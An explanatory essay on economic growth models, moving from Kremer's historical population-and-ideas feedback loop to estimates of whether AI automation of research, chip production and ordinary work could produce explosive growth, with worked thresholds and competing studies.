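An exponent of 0.55 is consistent with different values of r, depending on land's share. In Kremer's equation with λ = 1, it implies an r of 0.74 if land's share is one-third, but only 0.22 if it is a tenth. Both values are above their thresholds, as they must be if growth accelerated. Long-run history can therefore suggest that r was high enough for growth to accelerate at the time, but we can't determine the value of r from it alone.

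### Guesswork in the early figures

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier. Other published series offer little independent support because, as Roodman points out, their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. A widely used database puts the uncertainty in population estimates at ±100% for 10,000 BCE and ±75% for 1 CE. Roodman's output series is no better supported, since its figures before 1500 are mostly population multiplied by an assumed income per person.

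Kremer considered this problem. Random errors would hide the pattern, because a population estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. The compilers of his main source also seem to have believed that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off, so their guesses should not favour a smooth acceleration.

The acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends on very few numbers. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. Another series in his appendix, by the demographer John Durand, has about 300 million people in 1 CE instead of 170 million, and 510 million in 1500. Using those two figures instead, growth slows slightly, from 0.043% to 0.035% a year.

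Roodman tested his fit by raising or lowering all the figures together in line with their uncertainty, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But this test cannot detect the kind of error that matters here, a single wrong figure in the middle of the series.

### A few jumps instead of a smooth rise

Much of the remaining evidence would fit a history of separate jumps in the growth rate. On Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year among foragers, about 0.04% a year in the first ten millennia of farming, and up to 2% a year in the industrial age. Hanson (2000) had modelled world output as a series of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last. Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700 and estimated an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero,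 and an exponent of zero means steady exponential growth.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the post with Garfinkel, replied that a model with several jumps has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that growth seems to have accelerated continuously since 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that a single transition spread over a few centuries would look much the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World's population an unusual boost then. In a further reply, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but said he knew of no simple theory that produces such episodes.

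If the growth rate rose in jumps, there could be another jump. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier ones to a new growth mode in which output doubles within days or weeks. But jumps weaken the case that r was above φ, because farming, fossil fuels or better institutions might each have raised growth once, without a larger population producing more ideas.

### When growth began in England

The best recent evidence on when productivity began to grow comes from Bouscasse and colleagues, who used English wages and population, two of the better-measured series for the period. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If technology had improved much, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero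 until about 1600, then 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

Zero growth is consistent with Kremer's model, because his population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of only about 0.4% a decade, which is within the margin of error. The change around 1600 is harder to explain. World population was then about 1.5 times its level in 1200, so in Kremer's simplest model growth would rise from 0.4% to 0.6% a decade, well short of 2%. England could have moved ahead of the world average, since the model assumes that ideas spread and makes no predictions for single countries. Still, something other than the number of people probably determined when and where growth took off.

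Institutions are the usual explanation for why growth began. One well-known theory credits the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and made property more secure. On these estimates, growth began almost a century too early for that theory, and before the Civil War of the 1640s. Bouscasse and colleagues find the timing more consistent with the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the spread of printing and literacy, or the expansion of overseas trade. Kremer accepts that institutions explain most differences between countries and over short periods, but assumes that their effects average out over very long periods. That assumption fails if institutions improved only once, and permanently, just before growth took off.

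### When births stopped following income

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration had to end. Population can grow only so fast, so incomes rise once technology improves faster than that. At low incomes, people respond by having more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. Parents' time becomes more valuable as wages rise, and schooling makes each child more expensive. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s.

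This broke the loop because higher output no longer led to more people. With an r of 0.32 and a land share of one-third, the loop strength in Kremer's model is r/φ, or 0.96. In the modern United States, the same r gives a loop strength of only about 0.05. Roodman's projection for 2047 does not account for this change because his model's only variable is output, which raises future growth whether or not it leads to more people.

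The steady growth of the past century is therefore weak evidence against a future acceleration. As Davidson points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the same models that predict steady growth today can predict acceleration if output again produces more researchers. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2024 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu argues that AI systems working as researchers could restore this link between output and the number of researchers.

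History does not show that such a loop would be strong enough. The r of farmers improving their crops and tools may differ from that of machines doing modern research, and the inputs that stay fixed would be different too. A loop of the same strength could also run much faster than the historical one, because factories can produce computers far faster than the population grew. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of English incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and that after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses.

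## An economy in which machines do all the work

If machines could do every job, higher output would again lead to more researchers, as it did in farming societies. In the limiting case, the economy can use its output to increase every input except land and raw materials. Growth can then accelerate even if research has poor returns.

### When only land is fixed

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the automation of goods and the automation of research separately. If machines make all the goods, output is A · K, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, then

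growth rate of output = g + s · A − δ

Even if g, the growth rate of technology, never changes, A keeps rising, so output grows faster and faster. But output stays finite at every date.

If machines do all the research instead, while people still make the goods, output can become infinite in finite time. The proof assumes that λ is 1 and β is below 1, so r is above 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate a much lower r for the United States, 0.32. Trammell and Korinek conclude that with returns this low and a constant population, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth.

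Automating both research and production lowers the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth accelerates if r + d is above 1, where d measures the returns to all the inputs that output can buy. Since d is 1 − φ, where φ is the fixed-factor share, r must exceed φ. With an r of 0.32, returns are increasing as long as land and other fixed factors account for less than 32% of production. Natural resources now account for less than 5%.

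Research can be this unproductive because adding machines raises output almost in proportion, so ideas only have to make up for the shortage of land. Suppose one economy has always had twice as many machines and twice as much research as another, but the same amount of land, and land's share is 5%. The extra machines alone give it 1.93 times the other's output. An r of 0.32 makes its technology 25% better, which brings its output to 2.4 times the other's.

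The next table uses λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the values that give the 0.32, and the assumption that output can buy all research inputs. The last column applies once growth has settled into its long-run pattern.

| Fixed-factor share | Eventual rise in output from 1% better technology | Loop strength | Growth rate after each doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (people still make the goods) | 1.7% | 0.54 | × 0.77 |
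| 32% | 3.1% | 1.0 | × 1.00 |
| 20% | 5% | 1.6 | × 1.08 |
| 5% | 20% | 6.5 | × 1.16 |

Even in the last row, growth becomes ten times as fast only after output has risen more than 40,000-fold. For the foreseeable future, how fast machines can build more machines matters more than the acceleration from ideas.

### Train once, deploy many

AI workers also have a source of increasing returns that human workers lack. Every engineer has to learn their field separately, whereas a company can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI calls this "train once, deploy many".

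A company that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies, which doubles its output. It can also train its next model with twice the compute, and a better-trained model gets more done with each unit of compute that it runs on. Epoch AI estimates the size of this second gain from cases in which developers can trade one use of compute for the other. They can train a small model for longer, for example, or let a less well-trained model make several attempts and keep the best. Let T be the compute for training and D the compute for running the copies. If ten times the training compute reduces the running compute needed for the same result by a factor of 10^c, then

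output ∝ D · T^c

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both uses of compute multiplies output by four. If c were 0.5, it would multiply output by 2.8. Davidson and colleagues, who estimated the returns to chip research, use a figure equivalent to a c between 1 and 2, which would multiply output by between four and eight.

This gain requires no new algorithm. A trained model is nonrival, like one of Romer's designs. If training compute builds up over time, T^c follows the idea production function, with r equal to c. If c were 1, this r would be about three times the r of research in the American economy.

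Epoch AI applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all new chips go to training or running AI. If c is 1, doubling both the number of chips and the accumulated training compute doubles the growth rate.

The effect must eventually end, because training can replace compute used to run a model only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten. More training also can't reduce the compute a task needs indefinitely, since producing one new token, for instance, must take at least about one arithmetic operation.

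The fourfold gain also assumes stable prices. If a company sells four times as much AI work and the price halves, its revenue only doubles, so in money terms it has constant returns. If the price falls by more than half, it has diminishing returns. A company that uses its AI to design its own chips or algorithms is less exposed to falling prices because it doesn't have to sell the work.

### Three loops with different speeds

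Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which better AI can lead to more or better AI. The returns in the table are Davidson and colleagues' judgements, and the odds don't account for regulation and other human obstacles.

| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | All AI research | All intellectual work in chip research | All work in building and running chip factories |
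| Time for one round | About 3 months to train a model | Many months | Years |
| Returns (r) | Around 1 | Comfortably above 1 | Robustly above 1 |
| Chance that this loop alone accelerates | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Room for growth before physical limits | 10¹²-fold | 10⁶-fold | 10⁵-fold |

AI companies will probably automate software research first, since they know that work best and can generate the training data themselves. Some software gains arrive within days, because developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

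In the chip technology loop, AI would replace the researchers at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips. Their research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice and the experiments are physical. Each round also takes longer because factories have to adopt the new technology.

The production loop also requires robots that can mine materials, transport them, and build and run the factories. Its returns are the easiest to work out because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1 without any improvements. Better robot designs raise r above 1, and scarcer raw materials lower it. Erdil and Besiroglu's sum combines the same effects. With a 5% share for natural resources and an r of 0.32 for ideas, the total is 0.95 + 0.32, or 1.27.

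Davidson and colleagues add the r values of loops that run together. Software with an r of 0.7 and chip technology with an r of 0.5 would each slow down alone but accelerate together. The researchers put the chance of acceleration at 75% for these two loops and at 90% for all three. The loops are not independent, because all three will be weaker than expected if extra intelligence turns out to help research very little.

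The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is the one in which machines do all the work, but it is also the slowest. Software progress could therefore speed up, slow down after a thousandfold gain, and speed up again years later when robots start building chip factories. Forethought considers this sequence fairly plausible.

The physical limits are very rough estimates. For software, a factor of 10⁵ would bring AI training to the efficiency of human learning, and a further factor of 10⁷ is a guess at how far training could surpass the brain. Chips could improve about a hundredfold with present technology, and a millionfold if they came close to the minimum energy that physics requires for ordinary computing. The energy available on Earth limits chip production. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another factor of 10⁹.

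### Machines that build machines

The production loop can grow exponentially without new ideas. If a machine can build one copy of itself a year, and so can each copy, the number of machines doubles every year with no change in technology. This doesn't happen today because a new factory is useless without workers to run it.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast such growth might be, using a model in which labour's share is 70% and technology never improves. With 2023 chips and a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power, the hardware to match one worker costs about $15,000. Ignoring wear and tear, output then grows by 30% a year if the economy invests a fifth of it. A higher estimate of the brain's power raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output to grow as fast. Three years of cheaper chips, at the recent rate of 49% a year, would lower that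 share to 43%.

That calculation leaves out robots and their supply chains. Binder (2026) includes both in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The paper combines data on each industry's equipment with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly an economy could expand if it used its own products to build more capacity. With 2017 production methods and robots in place of workers, output would double roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure in *The industrial explosion*.

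The detailed calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle at a time. All the rows assume factories that run day and night.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones before | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each and need computing power | 0.9 years |
| Extracting materials and fuel takes twice as much equipment | 1.0 year |
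| Equipment waits 1 month and buildings 6 months before they are useful | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

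These speeds apply to an economy that already specialises in reproducing itself. Machinery would make up 17% of its output, compared with 1% today, and it would make few consumer goods. Binder expects the shift to such an economy to take several years. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

China's experience is a reason for caution. Erdil and Besiroglu note that its economy grew by only about 10% a year over long periods, and about 15% in its best years, even though hundreds of millions of people could move from farms to factories. A shortage of workers can't have been the only limit on its growth. Input-output tables include steel and electricity, but not planning mistakes, disputes over land or the time it takes to learn a new process. AI might reduce these problems too, but nobody has measured by how much.

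### Energy, land and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that AI able to do nearly all work would lead to economic growth of at least 30% a year this century. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls their study a useful thought experiment with a limited method. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their study applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

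Natural resources are the most direct challenge, since they remain fixed. According to Trammell and Korinek, sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow 67-fold. But an economy that doubled every year and never used resources more efficiently would need all the land within about six years and all the sunlight within about twelve. Long before that, it would be competing with farms and forests for land.

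Land slows growth even while there is plenty left. With land at a constant 5% of production, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology keeps improving at its historical rate of 1.5% a year, output eventually grows 30% a year, even if AI doesn't speed up research. But if machines can't easily replace land or energy, the share rises as machines multiply. With an r of 0.32, it could rise about sixfold before growth stopped accelerating. If it kept rising towards 100%, growth would eventually stop.

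Minerals look like a less serious constraint. Mining makes up about 1% of output, and the equipment needed to extract a given amount of copper, nickel, lead or zinc would probably rise two- or threefold over the first several doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that poorer ores would reduce growth by only about two percentage points a year. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are spread thinly through the earth's crust, so obtaining more of them mainly requires energy.

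Oil would run short much sooner, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching completely to solar power with batteries would lengthen the doubling time in the table's second row from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4 years. The third row, which only doubles the cost of extraction, is therefore optimistic for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

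There could also be a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up roughly 30-fold since the early farming era, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising in step with output. Erdil and Besiroglu use this record to calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this to between 10% and 33% after looking at land, energy and equipment. A single past bottleneck is very little evidence for either estimate.

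### The time it takes to build a factory

A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. An economy could still double in one year if its factories take two years to build, because builders can start the next factories before the last ones are finished and plan for the larger economy that will exist by then. If a mine takes three years to open and everything else doubles every year, they have to start enough mines for an economy eight times as large.

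Delay slows growth mainly because materials sit idle. They arrive gradually during construction, so a two-year project ties them up for about one year on average. This would raise the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.2 years, and even a four-year project would raise it to only 1.4 years.

In past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before in the cases most like robotics. A similar surge would let manufacturers of established kinds of robot double their output every 10 to 16 months. But those surges were in particular products, whose manufacturers could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Manufacturers could not do this if every industry had to grow at once.

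### Falling prices

When machines make some goods very cheap, people buy too little extra to keep their spending on them from falling. Those goods then make up a smaller share of the economy, and whatever is still expensive makes up a larger share. Aghion and colleagues use this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, to explain why agriculture and manufacturing have shrunk as shares of output while becoming more productive. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds goods up at their prices, so it could grow slowly while the number of machines soared.

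Binder avoids this problem by measuring physical output. This is the right measure for the production loop, because a robot can build another robot whatever either would sell for. Physical output also matters more than market value for military strength. But an annual doubling of physical output is not a forecast of GDP or living standards. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines reproduce themselves freely while consumer goods still need human labour. If machines' share in making consumer goods is one half, consumption grows only half as fast as the number of machines.

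Cheap products can also discourage investment. A company builds robots to earn a return, but if the price of robots halves every year, so does the value of the ones it already owns. Binder replies that countries and companies would continue investing to keep up with their rivals. If two equal countries had machines that could double in about ten months, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the capacity of the second after two years.

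### Regulation

Governments could limit large training runs, require a person to supervise AI in hospitals and courts, or restrict the data that companies may use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10% to 33% chance that regulation will keep growth below 30% a year. Their main argument is that the gains would be so large that not every country would give them up. They point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers still took out machines and plans, and England repealed the bans in the 1840s.

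That example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries. It is weaker evidence on whether a country can restrain a technology at home, as many have done with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which countries want because their rivals may have them. Binder adds that if one American state banned autonomous factories, another could welcome them.

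*How fast is post AGI growth*, a Forethought podcast interview, says that Binder's result of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is more plausible for rules that raise costs than for rules that forbid robots from running a factory. Regulators could also prevent very fast growth by slowing automation without stopping it. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year.

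### Work that people want people to do

People still pay to watch human chess champions, although programs play far better. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as other work where customers may insist on a human. Such jobs would not hold back the production loop, since robot factories don't need them, but they could hold back GDP because people would spend a growing share of their income on them.

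How much tasks reserved for people would limit output depends on their share of all tasks and on how readily customers accept substitutes. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5% to 10% realistic. If the share were 10% and the elasticity of substitution were 0.7, unlimited machine production of everything else would raise output about 2,000-fold. With a share of 25% and an elasticity of one third, which they regard as pessimistic, output would rise eightfold. That is growth of 30% a year if the rise takes eight years, but 7% a year if it takes 30.

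## An economy in which machines do some of the work: which efficiency gains count

Growth could start to accelerate long before machines do all the work, if AI takes over a modest share of it in several areas at once. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155, 2026), Davidson and colleagues calculate that, with the values they use, automating 13% of tasks across the economy would be enough. This low figure depends mostly on how fast research improves chips and on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

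### Two technologies that share a workforce

Suppose first that AI systems do all the research on software and on chips, and that the amount of money tied up in chips never changes. The size of the AI workforce then depends on effective compute:

E = S · H · M

S is software efficiency, H is hardware efficiency and M is the money invested in chips. A chip researcher gains as much from a 1% better algorithm as from a 1% better chip, because either increases the AI workforce by 1%.

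In steady growth, each technology grows at r times the rate of its research input. A 1% rise in effective compute therefore leads to r_S% better software and r_H% better chips, which together raise effective compute by a further (r_S + r_H)%. If r_S + r_H is greater than 1, the two technologies can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

We can add the two values only because both technologies enlarge the same workforce. If better telescopes helped only physicists, and better physics helped only telescope makers, a gain would have to pass through both fields before it returned to the one where it began. The product of the two values, rather than their sum, would then have to exceed 1. If both values are 0.6, their sum is 1.2 but their product is 0.36.

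### Output that buys chips

If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, M eventually rises in proportion to output. Inventions that have nothing to do with computing then speed up AI research too. For example, a cheaper fertiliser raises output, and the economy spends some of the extra output on chips.

The effect of total factor productivity on output depends on α, capital's share of ordinary production. As in the calculation for the United States, a 1% rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α) percent, or about 1.67% if α is 0.4.

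### Automation, sector by sector

The last step is to assume that people do most of the work. In each of four sectors, AI performs a fraction f of the tasks, and 1% more effective compute raises the total work done there by f%. Each sector returns part of the original 1% increase to effective compute.

| Sector | What 1% more effective compute leads to | Return to effective compute |
|---|---|---|
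| Production of goods and services | f_Y% more output, which buys f_Y% more chips | f_Y |
| Software research | f_S% more research, and so f_S · r_S% better software | f_S · r_S |
| Hardware research | f_H% more research, and so f_H · r_H% better chips | f_H · r_H |
| All other research | f_A · r_A% higher total factor productivity, which raises output and buys chips | f_A · r_A / (1 − α) |

The first row has no r because making more of the same goods requires no new ideas. Output rises by (1 − α) · f_Y percent at first, and by the full f_Y percent once ordinary machines have increased in proportion.

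Growth is explosive if the four returns add up to more than 1:

f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A / (1 − α) > 1

If AI did all ordinary work and no research, the sum would be exactly 1. Machines would build more machines, producing steady exponential growth without new technology.

Davidson and colleagues use an r of 5 for hardware, the value from the long record of transistor counts, and 0.32 for the rest of the economy. For software they use 1, near the middle of a very uncertain range. The left-hand side becomes

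f_Y + 1 · f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A

If AI does the same fraction of tasks in all four sectors, the sum is 7.53 times that fraction, so it passes 1 when AI does 13% of tasks. If AI works only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 17%. It is 20% for hardware research alone and about 100% for software research alone.

### From a threshold to a date

In the simulation, output becomes infinite after 16 years if AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, and after 9 years if it does 20%. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite in less than six years.

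The loop strength in that scenario is 1.33, lower than the 1.51 for 20% automation everywhere, yet the end comes sooner because software already improves quickly. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, but the pace also depends on how quickly each technology improves to begin with. Hardware has the largest coefficient, but its gains arrive slowly because someone has to build the new chips.

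Growth changes gradually around the 13% threshold. At 10% automation everywhere, the loop strength is about 0.75, so an initial gain of 1% grows to 1%/(1 − 0.75), or 4%, after all the rounds of feedback. Growth could then be several times as fast as without the loop, but it would settle at a steady rate. Just above the threshold, growth keeps accelerating, but very slowly at first.

### Hardware returns matter most, with one exception

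Changing one value of r at a time shows which efficiency gain matters. The table gives the share of tasks that AI has to perform for growth to become explosive.

| Values | All four sectors | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' values | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% |
| r_H = 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| r_H = 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
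| r_S = 0.5 | 14% | 18% | 20% | impossible |
| r_S = 2 | 12% | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| r_A = 1 | 12% | 17% | 20% | 100% |

Lowering r_H from 5 to 1 more than doubles the threshold for the whole economy, from 13% to 28%. Halving r_S raises it by only one percentage point. Tripling r_A, to the highest corrected estimate for the United States, lowers it by about two percentage points. The condition has no term for land, but giving land a 5% share of production would reduce the coefficient on f_Y from 1 to about 0.92 and leave the threshold at 13%.

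The 13% depends mainly on whether chips keep improving as they did between 1971 and 2014. The long-debated question of whether r for software is slightly above or slightly below 1 has almost no effect on it. Counting only the human thinking that AI would replace lowers the 5 to about 3, and it would fall to 1 only if chip progress slowed severely.

The six-year scenario is the exception. There, software research contributes 1.00 to the total and everything else only 0.33. If r_S were 0.5, the total would fall to 0.83 and growth would not explode. If r_H were 1 instead, the total would still be 1.13. Growth in this scenario explodes only if r_S is above about 0.67. Some estimates for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips are lower, because its researchers cannot run more experiments. Those estimates are probably too low for an economy that keeps adding chips, but nobody has measured by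 how much.

### Which jobs AI takes first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the emphasis on research. Epoch AI calculates that formal research accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in the United States, or a fifth of the growth in output per worker. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. The paper therefore concludes that automating ordinary work would create more value than automating research.

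Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities. Automating a tenth of all ordinary work would produce far more value than automating a tenth of chip research, but would add only 0.1 to the loop, compared with 0.5 for automating the chip research.

Epoch AI also expects AI to take on ordinary work before research, because research requires more than reasoning. It judged that an AI with only abstract reasoning skills could do six of the 14 tasks that a survey lists for medical scientists. The others involve handling samples, running equipment and coordinating people. If AI did half of ordinary work by the time it started doing research, it would need to do only about 8% of each kind of research for growth to become explosive. So far the order has been reversed. AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while most executives elsewhere report no effect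 on productivity.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Davidson and colleagues describe their simulation as simple. It doesn't explain how much people save, and its value of r comes from research by people, which may be a poor guide to research by AI. On both questions they refer to the survey by Trammell and Korinek.

The second question matters because automation could increase the research workforce far beyond anything in the historical data. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, points out that the usual models assume doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That requires an endless supply of useful tasks that people can do at the same time and whose results can then be combined. The paper describes this as implausible but still predicts that automated research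 will produce a technological explosion. As a rough guide, if λ fell to half its past value in every field, all three values of r would halve and the threshold would rise from 13% to 23%, making an explosion harder to reach but far from impossible.

The third assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between AI work and human work is exactly 1, which is implied by multiplying powers of the two. If the elasticity is below 1, the automation shares are the wrong numbers to use in the condition.

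### When tasks hold each other up

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Making the machines 1% better speeds up progress by s%, where s is the machines' share of the laboratory's spending. When tasks are complementary, this share never exceeds the fraction of tasks that machines perform. It rises when machines take on new tasks, but it falls when they get better at the tasks they already do, because the laboratory then spends less on those and more on whatever is still scarce.

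Even infinitely good machines would have a limited effect in this model. If they did half of the research tasks and the elasticity were 0.5, research would go four times as fast as with people alone on the same budget. If they did 90% of the tasks, it would go a hundred times as fast.

The same logic changes Davidson and colleagues' condition. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector and initially does as much work on each task as people do on each of theirs, and suppose the elasticity is 0.5. AI's share is then 20% and the loop strength is 1.51, as before. If effective compute rises a hundredfold and AI takes on no new tasks, its share falls to about 0.25% and the loop strength to 0.02. The total amount of work rises by less than a quarter.

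Something similar has happened with computers. In slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that people now carry 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of American income has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. If we apply a share of 4% to all four sectors, the loop strength is 0.3. This estimate is crude, since computers surely matter more in chip research than on farms, but it helps to explain why 40 years of rapid progress in computing did not cause explosive economic growth.

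### How fast automation has to spread

AI can keep its share of the work from shrinking only by taking on new tasks. For the standard formula, in which every task is equally important and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the requirement is

f / (1 − f) ∝ E^(1−σ)

The ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow at least as fast as effective compute raised to the power 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in compute requires a tenfold rise in the ratio, from 1:4 to 10:4. AI's share of the tasks would have to rise from 20% to 71%. With an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to reach 86%.

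If automation stops short of 100%, f stays constant while E keeps growing, and the loop strength falls towards zero. So a single task that only people can do eventually ends the acceleration, provided that nothing else can replace it. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That is true, but fast enough automation is a demanding condition.

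Automation has historically been far too slow. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The ratio of automated to human tasks therefore rose almost ninefold in 73 years. Effective compute is now growing about tenfold a year, if the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio would have to rise more than threefold every year. AI would have to match the whole 1950–2023 increase once every two years or slightly less.

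In AI research, the human share of the work may be shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli's main estimate implies that it shrinks almost 13-fold a year, which is more than enough, but his fit to a wider set of tasks implies only 2.7-fold, which is just short. No comparable measurement exists for nursing or plumbing.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026) build their whole forecast on such bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose full title promises that "weak links" will tame the growth explosion. A weak link is a task that limits the output of all the others. They set the elasticity at 0.3 and ask first what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

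(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%, or by 2% with an elasticity of 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth.

"Everything else stayed the same" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and output would rise by almost 80%, a much larger gain but still a one-off.

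The software calculation also does not contradict the six-year scenario, because Jones and Tonetti consider unlimited amounts of what software does today, while in Davidson and colleagues' model, software research makes AI more efficient, and AI can do other kinds of work.

In Jones and Tonetti's long-run model, research improves both machines and people, though machines improve much faster, and machines take over more tasks as their cost falls. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list 150 essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each year. On these figures, at least 87% of productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. They call the measurement heroic, and it is the weakest part of the study. Halving the automation rate cuts the estimated gap between the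 rates at which machines and people improve from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
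| Improvement in machines from 1% more research | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Loop strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

The outcomes in the last row apply if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades at least, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In the first column, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth rate which path the economy was on.

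The same efficiency gain matters most in both studies. Nearly all of the loop strength in the table comes from better machines, and the two futures differ only in how strongly research improves them. The 3.3% in the second column is between 1 and 5, the values that gave very different thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' study.

Jones and Tonetti derive the loop strength of 0.95 from a long-run capital share of 36%, but the parameter values printed in the March 2026 draft give 41%, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. With either of those shares, the loop strength is between 1.1 and 1.2, and growth eventually explodes in the first future too. They label the draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. About a month later, Charles Jones's slides gave growth of 13% instead of just under 10% at the corresponding point in the second future.

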